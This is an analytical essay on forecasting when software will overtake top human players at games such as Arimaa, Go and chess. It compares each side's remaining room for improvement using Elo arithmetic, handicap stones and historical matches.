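# Forecasting when software will overtake human players from how much each side can still improve

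## The idea of headroom and the games it has been applied to

A headroom forecast estimates when software will overtake the best human players of a game by comparing how much stronger each side can still become. Headroom is how much a side's playing strength can still rise. The upper limit for both humans and software is perfect play, which never worsens the result a player could force from the position. The gap is the strength of the best human players minus that of the best program on a given date. The crossover is the date when the best program becomes the stronger side under a stated test.

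At the start of 2005, humans still beat programs at both Go, which is more than two thousand years old, and Arimaa, which was not yet three. That February, the German player Frank Heinemann won 7–1 against Bomb, the best Arimaa program, according to *Arimaa Computer Championship and Challenge 2005*, the record kept by the International Computer Games Association. Go programs were further behind. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* dates a program's first win over a world-class Go player without a head start to 2009. *AI and Board Games*, a 2003 post on the blog Hear Ye!, lists prizes of $10,000 for an Arimaa program and $1,000,000, from a Taiwanese foundation, for a Go program. A forecaster in 2005 could have asked in which game programs would overtake humans first, and whether the games' ages helped to predict the answer.

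Headroom is how much a side can still improve. Software and the best human players both get stronger over time, so the gap between them closes only if software improves faster. A side with little headroom cannot keep improving.

Professionals have studied Go for centuries, so the human standard is nearly fixed, and almost any steady progress in software will eventually close the gap. Arimaa players in 2005 had barely started, so a program could improve every year and still fall further behind. But a game's age affects only how fast each side improves. The gap in 2005 was much smaller in Arimaa, which favored an earlier software win there even though the game's age favored one in Go. A program won the Arimaa prize in April 2015, eleven months before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

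### Arimaa

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa with his young son Aamir after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wanted a game that people could learn quickly and play with an ordinary chess set, but that a program relying on brute-force look-ahead would play badly. He published the rules in 2002, and Syed and Syed (2003) presented them in a journal along with a challenge to programmers. A $10,000 prize for a program that could beat selected human players while running on ordinary hardware was to stay open until 2020. The yearly match for the prize, called the Arimaa Challenge, was held from 2004 to 2015.

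Each side has one elephant, one camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, in descending order of strength. Players begin by arranging their pieces however they like on their own two back rows, which allows 64,864,800 set-ups for each side. A player wins by getting one rabbit to the far edge of the board. A turn consists of up to four steps, each taking one piece to an empty square beside it, and the player can use them all on one piece or divide them among several. Rabbits cannot step backwards. A stronger piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it, and a piece next to a stronger enemy cannot move unless a friendly piece is beside it. A piece on any of the four trap squares leaves the board if no friendly piece is next to it.

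The four steps give a player many choices each turn. David Wu, who wrote the program that won in 2015, puts the average at about 17,000 legal moves a turn in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, counting different orderings of the same steps only once. *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard*, a 2024 paper on the game's computational complexity, gives a figure of about 35 for chess. Wu does not think a large number of moves is enough to keep humans ahead of software, because it makes the game harder for people too. On his account, Arimaa helps people because the board changes slowly relative to the number of choices. Pieces move one square at a time, so a human can plan ahead and recognise familiar local patterns.

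Syed's own early experiments support this. Juhnke (2014), in *Computer-resistant chess variants*, reports that Syed's first attempt was more or less chess with four moves a turn. It had an enormous number of legal moves, but the position changed so much from turn to turn that Syed expected computers to dominate it even more than they dominated chess, and he dropped it. Juhnke, twice Arimaa world champion, is also sceptical of the protection offered by Arimaa's free set-up, which its designer stressed because it stops programs from memorising openings. Chess960 shuffles the starting pieces for the same purpose, but this hardly changed the balance between humans and computers.

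When one player is clearly stronger, a handicap can even the contest by giving the weaker player a head start. In Arimaa, the stronger player removes some of their own pieces. In the last game of the 2004 match against Bomb, Syed played without one of his rabbits and still won.

### Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Each player tries to surround more territory than the opponent and captures stones by enclosing them completely. The game has few rules. It has had professionals since the seventeenth century, and today's professionals usually begin serious training as children.

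Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra black stone that the weaker player puts on the board before White's first move. A 3-kyu player would take about four stones against a 2-dan player, who is four ranks higher. Professional ranks are closer together, and several may amount to a single stone. Forecasters can measure the gap between professionals and programs by the number of stones a professional must give a program to make the games even.

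A long ladder of ranks is also evidence of strategic depth, meaning the number of distinguishable levels of skill between beginner and perfect play. Noughts and crosses has almost none, and Juhnke points out that he can play it as well as any supercomputer. Arimaa had no ranks built up over centuries, but a Go player could still sense some depth in it. In *Arimaa*, a thread on a Go forum, hyperpape (2012) compared looking at expert Arimaa games to being a 30-kyu player watching professionals. This was one beginner's impression after a day with the game, and it can't show how much better than the experts it is possible to play. Nobody in 2005 could measure how far Go professionals were from perfect play either, and the belief that they had little headroom rested on the centuries of study behind them.

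### Elo ratings

Outside Go, the usual scale of strength is the Elo rating. Only differences matter on it. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, or roughly three wins for every loss, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91, or ten to one.

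In *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program*, Fotland (2006) put his program Bomb 125 points below the top human on the Arimaa website. The formula gives Bomb an expected score of about 0.33 against that player. Yet Syed won the 2004 match 8–0, as ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* records. If Syed stood 125 points above Bomb, he had only about a 4% chance of winning all eight games. Luck may explain the result, but fast games could also have inflated Bomb's rating. Fotland reports that the program did relatively better in them, rating about 100 points higher at 30 seconds a move than at the three minutes a move of tournament play.

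A rating also depends on who else is playing. Bomb entered the 2004 event at 1763 and the 2005 event at 1906, a rise of 143 points against a small group of opponents who were also learning the game. If those opponents had improved as fast as Bomb, its rating would have stayed the same. An Elo rating earned against humans therefore tracks the gap between the program and its human opponents fairly directly, but by itself it cannot show how much either side has improved.

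### How a program chooses a move

Most of the programs in this history chose their moves by search. The program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and assumes that both sides will pick what is best for them. *Building a Strong Arimaa-playing Program* (Zhong, 2005) gives the size of the resulting tree as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves at each turn and d is the depth in turns. For chess, with b at 35, four turns make about 1.5 million lines of play. The official Arimaa site does the same calculation for Arimaa with b at 20,000 and gets 160 million billion positions, which would take more than five years to search at a billion positions a second. Real programs search much less than the full tree because alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that a sensible opponent would never allow. Even so, Bomb completed only 10 or 11 steps of search in three minutes,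 less than three full turns, and Fotland thought that competing with strong players took at least five. People can play well with very little search. Zhong quotes a comparison from the 1997 chess match of two positions a second for Kasparov and 200 million for Deep Blue.

Since the search must stop long before the game ends, the program needs an evaluation, a formula that scores the positions where it stops. Bomb's evaluation started with material, counting 2.5 points for a cat, 11 for a camel and 18 for an elephant, while the value of a rabbit rose from 1 for the first one lost to 12 for the last. Fotland added terms for traps, pinned pieces and rabbits close to the goal. Good evaluation can substitute for search. Fotland tested Bomb on 50 positions in which one side could force a rabbit to the goal in 10 to 12 steps. Bomb solved all 50, in 1.2 seconds on average, using about 700 lines of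 code that estimated how many steps each rabbit still needed. Without that code, it solved 21, with ten minutes allowed for each position.

Faster hardware deepens the search without any new idea about the game, but a better evaluation usually needs one, and Bomb's programmer had to supply it by hand. This means that a game's novelty can directly hurt a program. After the 2004 match, Arimaa players found that they could sacrifice a piece to shut in the enemy elephant permanently, then win easily on the rest of the board. Bomb's evaluation could not adequately score such positions, so the discovery widened the gap between human players and the program, which had not changed.

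### Where the argument comes from

The headroom argument has no founding paper. It appears in remarks by Arimaa's designer, programmers and champions, and there is no good reason to credit it to one person. In his own forecast, on the Arimaa site, Syed estimated that at the current rate of hardware progress, a program that relied only on look-ahead would not beat the best human before 2020, though advances in artificial intelligence might bring the date forward. He did not account for human players getting better.

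In a 2004 conference paper, Fotland described how human players of Arimaa were improving too. When Syed invited him to write a program in January 2003, he judged the game harder for computers than chess but "still much easier than Go", and he expected to win, partly because people were "not very good at it yet". He started in February, and by May his program, Bomb, had the highest rating on the site, above every human. He left it alone for the summer and found in September that the human players had discovered several new strategic ideas and stopped blundering pieces away, and that a number of them now rated above Bomb. He worked on the program until the end of December but could not catch up. He concluded that top human play had improved faster than the programs. This compares two rates of improvement, but the evidence comes from one programmer who had taken several months off.

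Juhnke explicitly takes the remaining step in a 2014 article, arguing that gains depend on what is left to find. He retells the same episode and argues that humans could retake the lead only because "there were strategies “in there” to be discovered and exploited". In a shallow game, Bomb's May 2003 lead would have been permanent.

A game's youth does not clearly favour the humans, because it leaves software headroom too. Juhnke, writing as Fritzlein, discussed this in March 2010 on Wikipedia's *Talk:Computer Arimaa* page. Another editor had objected that Arimaa programs were weak only because few people had worked on them, and only for a short time. Juhnke answered that the same was true of the players, and that the best chess players were much better at chess than the best Arimaa players were at Arimaa. If anything, he thought, the programmers had the advantage, because Syed had promoted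 Arimaa as a computing challenge. The prize for a winning program was at least $10,000, while the human world champion's prize that year was $225. The other editor replied in 2011 that people pick up patterns quickly, while programs improve only as fast as someone can write them. Juhnke asked for an example and said that the ratings on the Arimaa site suggested the opposite. Neither gave figures. If the editor was right, humans should improve quickly at first in a young game, and software should then take a long time to catch up. On Juhnke's view, a game's newness favours neither side, so the forecaster has to measure the headroom of both.

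Go players who looked at Arimaa saw the same difficulty. With humans and programs both new to the game, hyperpape wrote, "you don't have a fixed target to aim for". After the 2015 result, another forum member, Uberdude, argued in *Arimaa* that the program's win was less impressive because the game was young and humans were probably still rather weak at it. The same reasoning had led Fotland to expect an easy victory in 2003. Human players of a young game are easier to beat but may improve quickly, so the game's age alone does not settle whether software overtakes them early or late. Software can also overtake humans while they still have headroom. After his program had won, Wu told Harvard SEAS, his university's engineering school, that Arimaa players were "still learning and refining their strategy".

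## Stating the forecast: what counts as overtaking and how the two rates combine

Wu's program Sharp won the Arimaa Challenge in 2015, but he wrote that July that it still had a small way to go before it would dominate the top humans, and that for now it was "merely competitive or favored". A forecast that software would overtake humans by 2015 was therefore correct if overtaking meant winning the prize, but not if it meant dominating the top players, so a forecaster has to choose a test before estimating any rates.

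### Choosing the test

The simplest test is a single match against the strongest human. In chess, software passed it in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, denied that this made Deep Blue better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that other grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have troubled the program more. Chance also matters a lot in a six-game match. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and that half-point would have tied the match. He lost the sixth after blundering on his seventh move.

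A lead in ratings depends less on any one game than a match result does. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings to date the crossover to 2006, nine years after Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue. The program Rybka 1.2 had reached 2902, against Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time. But a 51-point lead means an expected score of only 0.57, and the two ratings come from different lists, one for programs and one for people. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 on AI Impacts' figures, so a 50-point mismatch between the lists would move the date by more than a year.

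The precision of a rating also depends on the number of games. To enter the 2005 championship, an Arimaa program had to play at least 20 rated games against at least six opponents. A rating from 20 games between fairly equal players has a standard error of almost 80 points. Reducing that to 25 points takes about 200 games.

A harder test lets the human players practise against the program first. Practice helped Kasparov in his earlier match with Deep Blue, in February 1996. He lost the first game, studied the program's weaknesses, then won three of the next five and drew the others. Before the 1997 match, IBM's team worked in secret, and Kasparov relied on general advice about beating computers. By his own account, the advice worked perfectly in the first game but not in any later one. After the match, he asked for a ten-game rematch, with the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. The rematch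 never took place, so nobody knows whether the 1997 program could have beaten a Kasparov who had studied it.

In Go, software passed the rating test by a wide margin and still failed against prepared opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. The attacker won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. It created positions in which KataGo let a large ring of stones be captured. The attacker loses to amateurs, but human experts can copy its method and consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help.

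Those experts learned the weakness from the attacker, which had unlimited access to KataGo's neural network during training while KataGo stayed fixed. A test with practised opponents should therefore specify whether they may prepare with software, and whether the programmer may repair the program in the meantime. No set of Elo ratings can put all the players in order, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. A forecast in rating points suits the match and rating tests, but the test with practised opponents needs a separate judgment.

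### Time, hardware and the number of defenders

Whether a program or a human is stronger can depend on the conditions of play, even within the same week. In July 1998, the program Rebel played eight games against Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked chess player. Rebel led 4½–1½ after six fast games, four with five minutes per player (Rediff, *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand*, 1998) and two with fifteen. Anand then won the two slow games 1½–½ (Rediff, *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess*, 1998), but Rebel won the match 5–3. Two games are weak evidence of who was stronger at the slower speed, but the result fits the pattern Fotland found in Arimaa.

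Sharp shows the same effect over several years. Wu's ratings for the 2011, 2012 and 2014 versions are 114 to 159 points higher at 15 seconds a move than at two minutes, although the 2010 version's rating is only 10 points higher. If software is closing the gap at 50 points a year, a difference of 114 to 159 points moves the crossover by two to three years. Wu thought that at a week per move, a team of strong human players would probably be the favourite against Sharp, even if the program had some human help.

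Limits on hardware can also delay overtaking by several years. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware, according to *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). Restricting a program to one-sixteenth of the computing power removes four doublings, or 120 to 240 points, which would take 2.4 to 4.8 years to regain at a closing speed of 50 points a year. Deep Blue won on special hardware, which left open whether an ordinary program on a normal PC could compete with the top humans. Rebel's publicity presented its match against Anand as a test of that question. A forecast for desktop programs therefore needs its own estimate of the gap between them and the top humans.

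Adding defenders makes the test stricter. The Arimaa Challenge required a program to defeat three selected humans, with at least three games against each. Suppose that this means winning at least two games out of three against every defender, that the defenders are equally strong, and that the games are independent. A program as strong as they are has a ½ chance against each one and only a ⅛ chance of beating all three. With a 100-point rating lead it passes about 35% of the time, and with a 200-point lead about 62%. It needs a lead of roughly 150 points for an even chance. If its lead grows by 50 points a year, it reaches that point three years after drawing level with the defenders.

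Repeated attempts, by contrast, make the test easier to pass. A program that stays level with the defenders and tries every year has a 41% chance of passing at least once in four years. Organisers can also make the test easier by choosing defenders who are not the strongest players available. A forecast about a prize therefore needs to account for the number of attempts and the likely defenders, as well as the strength of the best human.

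### Two steady rates

Let G be the gap in Elo points under the chosen conditions. Software gains s points a year and the best human players gain h. After t years, the gap is

G − (s − h)t.

It reaches zero after G/(s − h) years, provided that s is greater than h.

In an invented game, software trails human players by 300 points and gains 100 points a year. If the humans don't improve, the crossover comes after 3 years. If they gain 50 points a year, it comes after 6, and if they gain 90, after 30. If overtaking requires a 150-point lead, the software has to make up 450 points instead of 300, which takes 4.5, 9 and 45 years.

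The forecast is very sensitive to errors when the two rates of improvement are close, because the forecaster divides the current gap by the difference between them. Suppose software trails by 300 points and gains 100 a year while humans gain 90. The gap then closes by only 10 points a year, so an error of 5 points in the human rate changes the closing speed by half. Software would overtake humans after 20 years if they gain 85 points a year, after 60 years if they gain 95, and never if they gain 100. If humans gain about 50 points a year, the same error only shifts the crossover between about 5.5 and 6.7 years from now.

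An error in the gap matters less, because it changes the time until overtaking only in proportion. If the gap is 330 points instead of 300, overtaking takes 10% longer. When the two rates are close, it is therefore better to spend effort measuring them than refining the estimate of the gap.

The two rates can also affect each other. After Fotland added code to Bomb that estimates a rabbit's distance from the goal, weak players could no longer beat it by sacrificing pieces to force a rabbit through. Strong players switched to immobilising pieces and winning material, and did not try for the goal until they were well ahead. AI Impacts likewise thinks that top chess players learn from programs, citing the world champion Magnus Carlsen's admiration for AlphaZero, though that example dates from long after the crossover. If better software makes humans improve faster, raising s in the formula without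 also raising h gives a date that is too early.

### When human headroom is finite

No group of players can gain 90 points a year forever. In the 30-year case above, the humans would gain 2,700 points, nearly the full gap between a chess beginner rated 800 and the strongest chess program of July 2020, which AI Impacts lists at 3558.

Let R be human headroom in Elo points. Estimating it is a separate task, but the fact that it is finite already limits the forecast. After t years, software has gained st points and humans have gained at most R. The gap is therefore at most

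G + R − st,

and the crossover comes no later than (G + R)/s years from now. If humans did not improve at all, it would come after G/s years. Human improvement can therefore delay the crossover by at most R/s years.

In the invented game, suppose human headroom is 400 points. The crossover then comes within 7 years, at most 4 years later than if the humans did not improve, even if they improve faster than software at first. For example, if they gain 150 points a year until they reach their limit, they gain all 400 in 2 years and 8 months, and the gap grows to about 433 points. Software then narrows the gap by 100 points a year and catches up 7 years after the start. The formula for two steady rates would have given no crossover.

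Players more often slow down gradually, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. One simple curve for their total gain after t years is

400(1 − e^(−0.2t)),

where e is about 2.718. The humans begin by gaining 80 points a year, and each year they gain about 18% of whatever headroom remains. With the same illustrative gap and software rate, the contest goes as follows.

| Years from now | Human gain | Software gain | Remaining gap |
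|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 132 | 200 | 232 |
| 4 | 220 | 400 | 120 |
| 5 | 253 | 500 | 53 |
| 6 | 280 | 600 | −20 |

The crossover comes after about 5.7 years, when the humans have gained 273 of their 400 points of headroom. Software would need about 1.3 years to gain the remaining 127 points, so the crossover comes that much earlier than the 7-year bound. A forecaster who measured the initial human rate of 80 points a year and assumed it would last would have predicted 15 years.

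The bound depends on software continuing to gain an average of 100 points a year until it reaches the human limit, 700 points above its present level. If progress is slower, the bound is later. Human headroom can prevent the crossover altogether only if software stalls below that limit, which did not happen in chess. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance, and its figure for the best program in 2020 is 676 points above the highest human rating ever recorded, though the two ratings again come from different lists.

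Software may also improve in jumps. Suppose it gains an extra 400 points at the end of year 2, when the gap in the table is 232. It immediately leads by 168 points, which gives it an expected score of about 0.72. Sharp made such a jump between its 2014 and 2015 versions, which Wu estimated at about 400 points from games between the two. The program's rating on the Arimaa site rose by less, from 2172 to 2487 at two minutes a move, but that gain of 315 points would also close the gap at once.

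But a crossover may not be permanent. If the programmer in this illustration stops work right after the jump, software stays 600 points above where it started, while the humans keep improving and retake the lead just before year 7. Arimaa players pulled ahead of Bomb in much the same way in the summer of 2003. A forecast should specify whether software only has to take the lead once or has to keep it, for example in every championship for three years.

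### Two readings of an unexplored game

An unexplored game can suggest an early crossover, because humans are still weak at it, or a late one, because they should improve quickly. Each conclusion is correct for a different comparison, and Fotland's experience with Arimaa supported both within a year.

Suppose that the human limit in a game is 700 points above today's best program, which gains 100 points a year. If people have already explored the game thoroughly, the best player might be 650 points ahead of the program and only 50 below the human limit. The program would then overtake people after 6.5 to 7 years, depending on how much they improve. If people have barely explored the game, the best player might be 300 points ahead and 400 below the limit, and the range would be 3 to 7 years. With the same software and the same human limit, people's inexperience can make the crossover earlier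 but not later.

If two games each have a measured gap of 300 points, the crossover comes after 3 to 3.5 years in the game where humans have 50 points of headroom, and after 3 to 7 years in the game where they have 400. The less explored game's greater headroom therefore points to a later date. The measured gap already reflects the humans' present weakness, so forecasting an earlier date because of that weakness would count it twice. Once the gap is measured, a game's youth should affect the forecast only through future improvement, including any quick gains programmers can still make.

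Which effect matters more also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. With a gap of 300 points and steady software progress of 100 a year, software cannot overtake humans before year 3, however little they improve. Until then, the size of the gap matters most, because it determines whether a jump would be enough. A 400-point jump at the end of year 2 puts software ahead immediately in the barely explored game. In the thoroughly explored game, where the gap is 650, the same jump leaves software 50 to 100 points behind, and it needs another six months to a year to catch up.

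Between years 3 and 7, whether software has overtaken the players depends on how fast they improve. After year 7, their rate of improvement no longer matters, because they can gain at most 400 points. A forecaster who doubts that software will overtake them by year 10 needs a reason to expect software to slow down or stall, or evidence that the players can gain more than 400 points.

### Giving the result as probabilities

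A single date doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. A forecaster can instead choose a low, middle and high value for each uncertain quantity and work out the crossover date for every combination. In the table below, the gap is still 300 points and humans still gain about 18% of their remaining headroom each year. Software gains 60, 100 or 140 points a year, and human headroom is 200, 400 or 600 points. All these values are illustrative.

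| Software gain a year | Human headroom 200 | Human headroom 400 | Human headroom 600 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 points | 7.6 years | 10.9 years | 14.4 years |
| 100 points | 4.1 years | 5.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 140 points | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |

The forecaster then assigns probabilities to the values, for example 50% to each middle value and 25% to each low or high value. If software's rate is independent of human headroom, the middle combination has a probability of 25%, each corner of the table has 6.25%, and each of the other four has 12.5%. Adding up the combinations that produce a crossover by a given year gives a 37.5% chance by year 5 and about 81% by year 10. If people learn from stronger programs, faster software will tend to go with larger human gains, which makes the earliest and latest dates less likely.

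The table leaves out jumps and stalls, which need their own probabilities. If there is a 5% chance each year of a jump large enough to close the remaining gap, the chance of a crossover rises to about 52% by year 5 and about 89% by year 10. If there is also a 10% chance that software stalls and never overtakes the humans, all the crossover probabilities are multiplied by 0.9. The forecast can then still give the probability of a crossover by a given year, but not an average date, because in some cases the crossover never happens.

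The finished forecast should include the test and its conditions. With these illustrative inputs, it could read: "There is a 9% chance that within 2 years a program running on an ordinary desktop computer will be rated higher than any human player on the same list, after at least 200 games at three minutes a move. The chance is 46% within 5 years and 80% within 10. There is a 10% chance that it will never happen."

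## Estimating how much human play can still improve

The bound (G + R)/s needs a value for R, the human headroom. The distance from the best human player to perfect play is probably too large a value, because perfect play may demand more calculation than anyone can do at the board. Players will cover only part of their headroom before software overtakes them. In the invented game, perfect play might be 1,500 points above the best human and the human limit 400 points above, with players gaining only 273 points before software catches up. The distance to perfect play matters to the forecast only as an upper limit on R.

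How much people can improve also depends on how strong their teachers are. Before the crossover, no program is stronger than the best humans, so R should cover the improvement people can make without a stronger teacher. Evidence from Go suggests that a stronger teacher made a large difference.

### Indicators a forecaster can observe

A game's age is the easiest indicator to look up. It measures how long people have had to make discoveries, but not how many people searched or how well. Despite Go's long history, its professionals found better opening moves within a few years of getting access to stronger programs.

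The number of players is a better guide to how much effort people have put into a game. More players produce more games and make it more likely that someone exceptionally talented takes it up. But the number overstates how widely people have searched for good moves if everyone learns from the same few players. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that, before strong programs existed, Go players studied by going over top players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. A good move that no top player considered could stay undiscovered for a long time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that even experts can fail to adopt a better option when they already know one that works.

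When a game has few players, more is left to discover, which raises human headroom, but fewer people are looking, which lowers the yearly rate of improvement. By this reasoning, Arimaa players had plenty of headroom in 2005, but the size of the player pool was not enough to predict how quickly they would improve.

How much professionals have studied a game indicates how close its players are to the best that current training methods can produce. If hundreds of people train full-time from childhood and their results have levelled off, more of the same training will probably add little, although a new method can still add a lot.

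The closest we have to a direct measure of how fast human play improves is how quickly new champions beat old ones. If a new champion scores 64% against the old one over many games, the Elo formula puts the new champion 100 points ahead. But the old champion may have declined or stopped practising, and among players of nearly equal strength the title will change hands by luck even if nobody improves. Juhnke won the Arimaa world championship in 2005 and again in 2008, so a player who lost the title had not necessarily fallen behind permanently.

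A forecaster can also try to estimate headroom from how quickly yearly gains shrink. Suppose the best players gain 73, 59 and 49 points in three successive years. Each gain is about 82% of the one before, and if that continues, the later gains add up to about 220 points. If the third gain is 60 points instead of 49, the average ratio rises to about 91% and the later gains add up to about 580 points, more than twice as many. A yearly gain is the difference between two ratings, and even if each rating is based on 200 games, that difference has a standard error of about 35 points. Three years of results therefore cannot distinguish a headroom of 220 points from one of 580. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds an idea that starts a new round of gains.

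### Juhnke's four signs of strategic depth

In his 2014 article, Juhnke gives four questions for judging whether a new game has strategic depth. Nobody can prove a new game's depth in advance, so he offers them as plausibility arguments based on early play.

His first question is whether people can play blindfold, remembering where the pieces are from what they are doing. Most adults could play noughts and crosses blindfold, but only because it has nine squares. On a larger board, blindfold play shows that experts have organised the position into meaningful groups, and so that the game contains something to understand, but it does not show how much more they could understand.

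The next test is whether an expert who spends only seconds on each move can beat many beginners at once when they have plenty of time to calculate. This tests whether understanding can substitute for calculation, but a shallow game can pass if the opponents are weak enough. Ken Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, points out in *The New Chess World Champion* that a player who knows noughts and crosses may score over 75% against a beginner who blocks immediate threats and otherwise moves at random. Opponents with some experience make the test harder, but even then it shows only that there are levels of skill below the expert's, not how far humans could improve beyond it.

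Juhnke also asks whether evenly matched players often win in different ways, because a variety of styles suggests that a game has several important strategic themes. Both high and low variety can mislead. Players of a new game may try many plans because nobody has worked out which ones are bad. As they learn, they may drop the bad plans and play more alike while getting stronger. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, mention earlier research linking exposure to board game programs with both better moves and convergence on fewer patterns.

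The last question is whether players' ideas of what to play for are still changing. If they are not, Juhnke thinks, players can perhaps improve only in execution and not in strategic understanding. This is the most useful of the four questions for a forecast because it concerns progress beyond the current level. A change of goals is good evidence that players can still improve if those who adopt the new goals also start winning more. Otherwise it may be only fashion. A lack of change is weaker evidence that they can't improve. Go professionals rethought long-standing principles after 2016, so they still had more to learn while those principles were stable.

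Juhnke's main example is Arimaa, where he already knew that people had retaken the lead from Bomb. A fair test would be to ask the four questions about several new games before anyone knew how much their players would improve. Even then, the yes-or-no answers would not give a value for R. They can help a forecaster judge whether 50 or 500 points of headroom is more plausible, but not whether to use 400 or 600.

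### Handicap against a perfect player

In Go, professionals can express their distance from perfect play as the number of handicap stones they would need. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a discussion on a Go wiki, repeats a passage from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*. Wilcox wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional reportedly would not bet his life against God without four stones. A contributor to the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* recalls a similar remark by Shin Jinseo, one of the strongest professionals since AlphaGo. Shin supposedly believed he was three stones from perfect play and would bet everything he had on a four-stone game. The contributor was quoting from memory, and another doubted Shin would still say it.

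The estimates of three and four stones may be compatible. A professional expects an even game with three stones, but someone betting their life would want a fourth to be almost certain of winning. Both figures are guesses, because nobody has met such an opponent. Professionals can judge how much they lose through mistakes they recognise, but not through mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

A handicap game against a perfect player might not properly measure how far humans are from perfect play. If Black starts with five extra stones, White may have no way to force a win. Every move then loses equally, so perfect play gives White no reason to choose the one most likely to confuse a human. Another contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* adds that a perfect player might settle for too little territory early on because it would assume a perfect opponent, and then be unable to recover when the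 human made mistakes later.

A program trained on the typical mistakes of professionals might therefore beat them at a larger handicap than a perfect player could. Uberdude joked in *3 stones handicap against AI* (2019) that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil", where God plays perfectly and the Devil exploits their weaknesses. A handicap measures both how well the stronger side plays and how well it exploits a particular opponent.

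Tests between programs have a similar problem. In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Vargo matched KataGo against an older version of the program Leela Zero that had about professional strength. KataGo won even after giving many handicap stones, but Vargo thought the test might be unfair. Leela Zero's evaluation put it so far ahead at the start that it seemed to play too cautiously. A human professional might use the same stones better, so the result doesn't directly measure the gap between KataGo and professionals.

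### Counting levels of skill

Regan uses a measure from László Mérő's 1990 book *Ways of Thinking*. Two players are one class apart if the stronger expects to score 75% against the weaker, a gap of about 200 Elo points. Mérő defined the depth of a game as the number of classes between a typical adult beginner and the human world champion.

For chess, Regan puts the beginner at 600 and Kasparov, the champion in 1990, at 2800, which gives a range of 2,200 points, or a depth of 11 classes. He recalls, with some uncertainty, depths of 10 for draughts and backgammon, 11 for bridge, 14 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 25 for Go. The figures come from a discussion of Mérő's book that he read in the 1990s and did not keep.

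Mérő's depth counts only the classes that people have already reached, up to the human champion. It is therefore a lower limit on strategic depth and does not estimate human headroom, the amount by which human play can still improve. If the champion improves by 200 points, Mérő's depth rises by one class, although the game has not changed and human headroom has shrunk by 200 points.

The number of classes also depends on what is treated as one contest. In tennis, the stronger player wins a larger share of sets than of single points, so counting by sets gives more classes. Regan uses an artificial rule to show how chance can hide skill. Before each game, the players toss a coin. If it lands heads, they play normally, and if it lands tails, a second toss decides the winner. Under this rule, nobody can expect to score more than 75%, and even Go has a depth of one. Regan thinks neither problem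 matters much for most board games, although both do for games such as backgammon.

Depth is also a poor guide to when programs will overtake humans. In early 2015, Regan noted that Go was 11 classes deeper than shogi, where humans were barely holding off programs. At nine years per class, Go players would have had another 99 years, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Regan had warned players not to count on the 99 years, because programs also improve through better algorithms and sudden jumps.

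Regan also estimates the rating of perfect play, and so how far humans are from it. His statistical model compares human moves with a strong program's choices and relates the size of the errors to the players' Elo ratings. He then extends the curve to the point where a player makes no errors. Using the program Rybka 3, he puts that point at 3570. Adding a second program, Houdini, suggested a figure below 3500. The curve fits human players rated between 2000 and 2700, but Regan acknowledges that it might bend upwards beyond that range. The method also counts Rybka's preferred move as correct even where Rybka is wrong, so someone who always chose that move would make no errors on this measure.

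A separate argument uses draws to estimate the highest possible rating without knowing what perfect play looks like. If a human rated 2800 draws one game in 50 against a program and loses the rest, the human scores 1%. Under the Elo formula, that means a gap of about 800 points, so the program's rating cannot exceed 3600. A program rated 4000 could draw only one game in 500 against that player. Regan thought that the best programs of the time, rated about 3300, might already be able to draw at least one game in five against any opponent. That would keep every player's rating below 3700.

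Another method, based on how much strength programs gain from extra speed, suggested a rating of 4000 to 4500 for perfect play. By these estimates, perfect chess is from less than 650 to about 1,650 points above Kasparov's peak of 2851. The low end looks doubtful because the best program of 2020 was rated above 3500, though on a different rating list. The draw argument is harder to apply to other games. Regan reports that fewer than 2% of top shogi games end in draws, and Go tournaments usually have rules that make draws impossible.

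### Why a ceiling in points need not fix a ceiling in Elo

A forecaster might accept that professionals are three stones from perfect play and try to convert that gap to Elo. BobMyers understood the American Go Association's system to assume that a player wins 83% of games against someone one stone weaker and 97% against someone two stones weaker, though he thought those percentages were high. They correspond to about 275 and 604 Elo points, so three stones would be between 800 and 900.

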